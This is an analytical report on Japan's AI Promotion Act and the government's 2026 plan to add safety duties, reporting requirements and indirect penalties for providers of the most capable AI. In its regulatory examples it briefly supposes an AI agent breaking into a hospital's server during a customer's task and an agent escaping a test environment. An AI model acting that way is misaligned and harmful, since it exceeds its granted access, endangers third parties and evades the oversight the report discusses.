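The cabinet committees of both houses noticed the problem of companies that refuse to cooperate and attached resolutions to the bill. These resolutions have no legal force but put political pressure on the government. In its resolution of 24 April, the lower-house committee told the government to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive demands for disclosure. It also asked the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignore guidance on serious risks, and to act on the result. On 27 May, the upper-house committee extended this request to foreign businesses and called for stronger international cooperation and a system for detecting accidents early.

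In both committees, the parties that voted for the Act, which has no penalties, also asked the government to consider regulation if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, with stricter rules for greater risks. They wanted continual review of the Act, the Basic Plan and the guidelines, and research on alignment, which they defined as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and goals. The upper house committee also addressed jobs and warned against using AI as an easy excuse to cut public and private staff.

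### The plan and guidelines of December 2025

The government's draft of the first Basic Plan under the Act followed the same priorities. According to a news report translated in thinknablog's *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割 政府の初基本計画案、全容判明* (2025), the draft aimed to raise the share of people using generative AI from about 25% in the 2024 financial year to 50% in the near term and eventually to 80%. It also sought to attract 1 trillion yen in private investment and to strengthen the institutions responsible for safety. The measures against misuse were still abstract, according to the report. The usage targets are easy to check, but they don't measure whether users are safer.

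Under the Act, the Strategic Headquarters published guidelines on 19 December for developing and using AI appropriately. Clifford Chance (2026) describes them as voluntary, risk-based and in line with international norms. They do not replace the AI Guidelines for Business. The Cabinet Office had planned for Article 13 guidelines to address everyone involved with AI, including universities and other research bodies, and counted the existing business guidelines as one example of what the article covers.

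### Arguments over a promotion-first law

Supporters of the Act argued that Japan already had most of the laws it needed. Hiroki Habuka wrote in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, that Japan could reasonably rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures because AI mainly amplifies existing dangers. This argument is convincing for fraud, defamation and biased hiring, where AI changes the method more than the harm. It is weaker for loss of control, for which the study group had found no law.

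Flexibility was another argument. Practitioners interviewed for IAPP's *Japan passes innovation-focused AI governance bill* noted that Japanese authorities often treat penalties as a last resort and that the government could develop enforcement powers later. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) also praised Japan for managing risk without excessive regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum saw the Act as a signal to investors that they could build and test AI in Japan with little legal burden, but cautioned that data, computing power and skilled staff also influence where companies invest.

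Critics doubted that goodwill would be enough. Even the Future of Privacy Forum, which thought public criticism could be a strong deterrent in Japan, recognised that the Act might look weak beside the European Union's fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. South Korea's AI law falls between the two, with corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000. By April 2026 the LDP itself was complaining that the lack of penalties limited the government's power over uncooperative companies, Asia Today reported.

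Article 7 is hardest to apply to foreign companies, although it makes no exception for them. The study group wanted equal treatment so that Japanese companies would not face a burden their foreign competitors avoided. It suggested working through a foreign company's Japanese branch or representative where one exists. A developer with neither has less reason to fear bad publicity in Japan, and the Act does not require it to appoint a contact for officials.

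Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo examined the Act's first results in the journal *Risk Sciences*. According to the publisher's summary, KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026), they saw the underuse of AI as the urgent problem for Japan, which is ageing and short of workers. They thought voluntary rules could work there because companies care about their reputations and are used to administrative guidance, the ministries' practice of steering them through recommendations. That tradition may not transfer easily to AI. A bank follows its regulator's advice partly because the regulator has other powers over it, but an AI developer needs no licence from the Strategic Headquarters.

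Wang and Yokoyama found that personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act and that companies' trial use approached international levels. The gap in deployment between large and small companies did not narrow, because smaller ones still lacked the money, engineers and managerial authority to rebuild their systems. It is hard to credit the Act with the rise in personal use, which had apparently gone from 9% to about 25% before the law took effect. They also warned that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, severe events, and that a law built around promotion could make later regulation harder to introduce. They saw yearly revision of the Basic Plan as a partial remedy, since it lets the government change its policy without amending the law. Revising the plan cannot, however, give the government new powers over companies.

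### The Act and METI's model

Several analysts, including the Future of Privacy Forum, treat the Act as a product of agile governance. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* describes it as giving "concrete form" to an agile approach involving many parties. The drafting record supports a looser connection. In its memo to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet Office did not cite METI's reports. It modelled the bill on other Japanese framework laws, above all a 2014 law on health and medical strategy. The word "agile" appears in the memo, but it describes how AI research, development and use overlap, not how to govern them.

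The ideas had nevertheless spread through the government by then. In slides from 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office justified soft law and goal-based thinking by saying that AI was changing in fast and complex ways. The study group made flexible rules one of its four principles, and the first expert it heard from was George Shishido, the vice chair of METI's Governance Innovation group. This is good evidence of shared reasoning and personnel, but it doesn't establish that the drafters set out to put METI's model into law.

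The Act most closely resembles METI's design in the role it gives the state, which studies harmful cases, revises its plan and guidelines, and reviews the law itself. The Act leaves out most of what METI wanted from companies. It sets no binding safety or fairness goals and does not require companies to explain publicly how they control risks. Japan's statute on digital platforms, which took effect in 2021, is closer to METI's design in that respect because it requires disclosure and self-assessments. The Act also lacks the turnover-based fines METI proposed in 2021, so it cannot offer leniency to a company that reports its own failures.

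## The first tests of the Act and the plan for penalties, 2026

On 18 November 2026, less than fifteen months after the AI Promotion Act came fully into force, a Cabinet Office working group reported that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. That article gives officials no power to compel cooperation. The group proposed duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI, and nine days later the government outlined a bill.

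### Companies that did not cooperate

The working group did not name the companies involved in the investigations or say what officials had asked them, 日本時事新聞 reported. Article 16 would plausibly cover the sexualised images that people made in early 2026 with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, but the group did not link the lack of cooperation to Grok or any other case.

Without those details it is hard to judge the reasoning behind the Act. The 2025 study group expected Japanese companies to respect a duty without a penalty. It may still have been right if only foreign companies held back, but its expectation looks much weaker if Japanese companies did so too.

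Members of the working group had raised doubts about Article 16 at their first meeting, on 28 October. The minutes do not identify the speakers. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), members thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. They also questioned whether officials could ask for reports when harm was only likely, since Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been harmed, which is too late for a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid. Industry laws don't solve this problem, because they mostly regulate the use of AI rather than its development and testing.

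### From the second Basic Plan to the outline bill

Concern about cyberattacks was the main reason the government changed course. In an emergency proposal on 19 December 2025, the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee had called for developers around the world to ask AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release, and for AISI to become better at assessing cybersecurity. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller Basic Plan by the following summer that would cover institutional reform, among other subjects. The Cabinet Office recorded four working-group meetings on that reform in February and March 2026, and three on strengthening AISI.

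In June the government gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft plan. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, called this far too short for a plan with such wide effects and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the guidelines of December 2025. Most organisations cannot consult their members in a week, which limits the wide participation that METI's model needs.

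Takaichi told the Strategic Headquarters on 10 July that advanced AI brought new risks such as misuse in cyberattacks. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she promised to review the AI Promotion Act and related systems so that the government could evaluate advanced AI models. The cabinet adopted the second Basic Plan on 14 July. The law firm One Asia Lawyers Group highlighted the plan's commitment to "active and constant" review of the Act, which goes further than the 2025 review clause, which set no date.

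On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to proceed with the review and to strengthen AISI further, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The working group met six days later under George Shishido, formerly vice chair of METI's Governance Innovation group. Its other members were two academics, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Unlike the study group that prepared the 2025 Act, it had no member from a consumer organisation.

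The group heard from six companies on 11 November and considered its fuller draft on 18 November by circulating papers instead of meeting. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that the government presented the outline of a bill on 27 November, 30 days after the group first met. The government aimed to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament.

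### Which AI and which risks

The working group kept the policy of promoting AI. It thought regulating the development and use of AI as such was inappropriate, and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep covering most risks. To identify the exceptions, the secretariat divided AI systems by a performance threshold, and risks into a specified group and all others. Only the specified risks from systems above the threshold would need new binding rules.

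Those risks are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. Bias is not one of them, so a biased lending model would stay under the existing rules, however many applicants it harmed. So would a highly capable chatbot that gave biased advice on hiring.

The new duties would apply to companies that provide AI as a service. The secretariat reasoned that criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do, but do not cover providers. The group also considered exempting specialised services whose design keeps the risk low. It was wary of imposing the full duties on a company that merely builds someone else's model into its own product, since the original provider is better able to make the model safe.

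### From a safety duty to a penalty

If a company offered a powerful AI agent that many people in Japan used, it would have a legal duty to take safety measures. According to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a provider would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers.

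If a company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's server while carrying out a customer's task, and the hospital has to cancel operations, the company must report this to the government. Officials can then require more information, such as how the agent gained access and what tests the company had run. If they find the safeguards inadequate, they recommend changes. If the company ignores the recommendation, officials can order the changes, and the company faces a penalty if it disobeys.

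The working group called such penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for defying the state rather than for how it developed or used AI. The invented company may have broken its safety duty well before the agent reached the hospital, but the amended Act would not penalize it for that breach as long as it reported the incident, answered officials' questions and fixed the fault when told to. If it concealed the incident, it could be penalized, since the group also proposed penalties for breaching the reporting duty.

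This arrangement has something in common with METI's 2020 argument that a company that fears blame will hide evidence. It also responds directly to the companies that did not cooperate under Article 16. Its weakness is that a first failure carries no penalty, even though one involving a biological weapon could kill a great many people. Members had suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the group's November draft rejected direct penalties and did not list emergency orders among the matters for the law.

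The group wanted companies to report serious harm that had occurred, and wanted officials to be able to collect information when such harm had occurred or was likely. If an agent escaped from a test environment without damaging anything, its developer would apparently have no duty to report the escape. Officials could ask about it only if they learned of it some other way.

The draft was also inconsistent about what would trigger penalties. In one passage the group proposed penalising companies that did not follow a recommendation, but its list of provisions mentioned breaches of an order or of the reporting duty. The later accounts of the outline are closer to the second version. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a longer text from Jiji, describes penalties for businesses that disobey orders, and Kyodo reported that an order would come between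 the recommendation and the penalty.

### Reported fines and prison terms

Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, published by the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year for individuals, and on-site inspections. Faisal also reported that the government could penalise false reports and publicly name companies that did not comply.

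These figures remain unconfirmed. The working group's draft of 18 November did not specify the type of penalty or a maximum, and the Jiji and Kyodo accounts of the 27 November outline mention no amounts, prison terms or inspections. Faisal may have seen fuller coverage, but gave no source for the numbers.

If the amount given for the fine is correct, it is small by international standards. In the secretariat's comparison, the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and California and other American states set civil penalties of up to $1 million. Japan's fine would also not be linked to turnover, although METI had proposed such a link in 2021. Inspections might matter more than the fine, because officials would no longer rely entirely on the company's own account.

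### An unsettled threshold

The most important missing detail is how capable an AI system must be before the duties apply. The secretariat compared two foreign approaches based on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California and other American states set the threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

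Members of the working group expected that models would need less computing power over time to reach a given level of ability. A fixed computing threshold would then exclude models as dangerous as those it had once covered, so members suggested measuring capabilities as well. Capabilities track risk more closely but are harder to predict, because a developer can estimate computing power before training a model but may not know what the model can do until someone tests it. The group also wanted companies to be able to tell in advance whether the law applied to them, and members warned that uncertainty would discourage investment in useful projects.

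AISI could do some of this testing. The group proposed expanding AISI's role by law but did not specify its new powers, and the five matters it listed for the law did not include a requirement to get approval before releasing a model. Faisal reported that AISI would assess the performance of AI and the adequacy of its safeguards, and that the government would designate the companies covered. A company would then at least know whether it was covered, though only after officials had examined its service.

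The second threshold, use in Japan, is equally vague. The group wanted to cover services used there "to a certain extent", and Kyodo described a minimum number of users. A threshold based on use gives a foreign provider fair notice that Japanese law applies to it, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker needs only one account.

### What companies wanted

Anthropic Japan, the local arm of the American developer of Claude, gave the clearest support for binding rules. It told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and favoured government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. The binding duties it proposed included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process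 towards any legal duty.

Google was more cautious, advising against a rigid approach and opposing duties that companies would have to meet before offering a service. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit existing reporting on cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. That would reduce paperwork but also exclude most near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a fault. Google did want safety standards to apply to every company, regardless of its size, its country or whether it published its models' weights.

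SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer in the SoftBank group, asked officials to demand only the information they needed and to limit the burden of handing over trade secrets. It also worried that Japanese companies would bear the costs of safety if the law did not apply to services and servers abroad.

Many of these requests match limits in the 18 November draft, including protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and no duplicate reporting. This is only weak evidence that the companies shaped the plan. The secretariat had prepared the safety duty, reporting, recommendations and orders for the meeting where the companies spoke, so any influence probably affected the limits on those powers more than the powers themselves. Outsiders cannot compare every submission with the result because the Cabinet Office withheld the papers submitted by OpenAI Japan and the Japanese developer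 Sakana AI.

### Enforcing the law abroad

The working group thought the law should obviously cover foreign services that are used enough in Japan, but applying it to them is harder. Members shared SB Intuitions' concern that weak enforcement abroad would put most of the burden on domestic companies. Kyodo had said that protecting Japanese users would be an unresolved problem if the rules covered American developers.

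Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent representatives to the working group and have reason to protect their business in Japan. A developer without staff or assets there could ignore a fine more easily. The government might try to block the developer's service or pressure its Japanese partners, but the group did not include either measure among the matters the law should cover.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose an even harder problem. Members asked what to do when nobody can identify the developer. Officials may then be able to reach only the company that builds the model into a Japanese product, yet the group was reluctant to give such companies the full safety duties. It reasoned that the original provider would already have made the model safe under the law, but this cannot be assumed of an anonymous developer.

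### Training data stays voluntary

The government chose a softer approach to the data used to train generative AI. In draft intellectual property rules with no legal force, it urged companies to disclose how they collected the data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reported in August that the new principles also covered overseas companies offering AI in Japan.

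The draft code of January 2026 used "comply or explain." The Japan Association of New Economy commented that the standard for an acceptable explanation was unclear and asked for examples of both compliance and explanation. It also asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on, and whether companies could use their existing corporate reports instead of a new format.

A business group raised these objections, but the same vagueness could also hurt writers and artists. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books needs to know what the company collected. The company might reply that its data sources are trade secrets, and without a clear standard she cannot tell whether that is an adequate explanation. Even if it is plainly inadequate, the code provides no penalty. She would have to rely on copyright law, probably without the information that would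 help her most in court.

The November plan does not strengthen the code, since copyright infringement is not among the risks that the working group selected for binding rules.

### Removing legal obstacles to AI

The government was loosening rules for many users while it prepared stricter ones for a few providers. On 10 July, the day Takaichi promised to review the AI Promotion Act, parliament passed a law that made it easier to use personal data for AI development and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

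Officials still saw too little use of AI in industries that are short of workers. Only 8.9% of organisations in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport used generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). In October the government asked companies to say by the 30th which rules stood in their way, 日本時事新聞 reported. Kihara wanted general principles for the reform by the end of the year. By early December the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules, according to Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026).

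Some rules reserve certain work for licensed professionals. A panel that first met at the Digital Agency on 24 November is considering how much of this work AI may do. It is also considering who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make, such as an order above the user's budget. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. A separate council on regulatory reform has taken up self-driving taxis and the use of AI in licensed professions, and expects to report around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026).

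Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group that a simple choice between tightening and loosening regulation was no longer adequate. The government can do both, since a hospital's use of AI to write up notes has little to do with a model that can help make a weapon. But the government justifies its narrow AI law partly on the grounds that existing statutes cover everything else. Licensing rules can obstruct software, but they can also protect patients and clients, so if officials relax them, they will need to decide who checks the AI's work and who pays when it is wrong.
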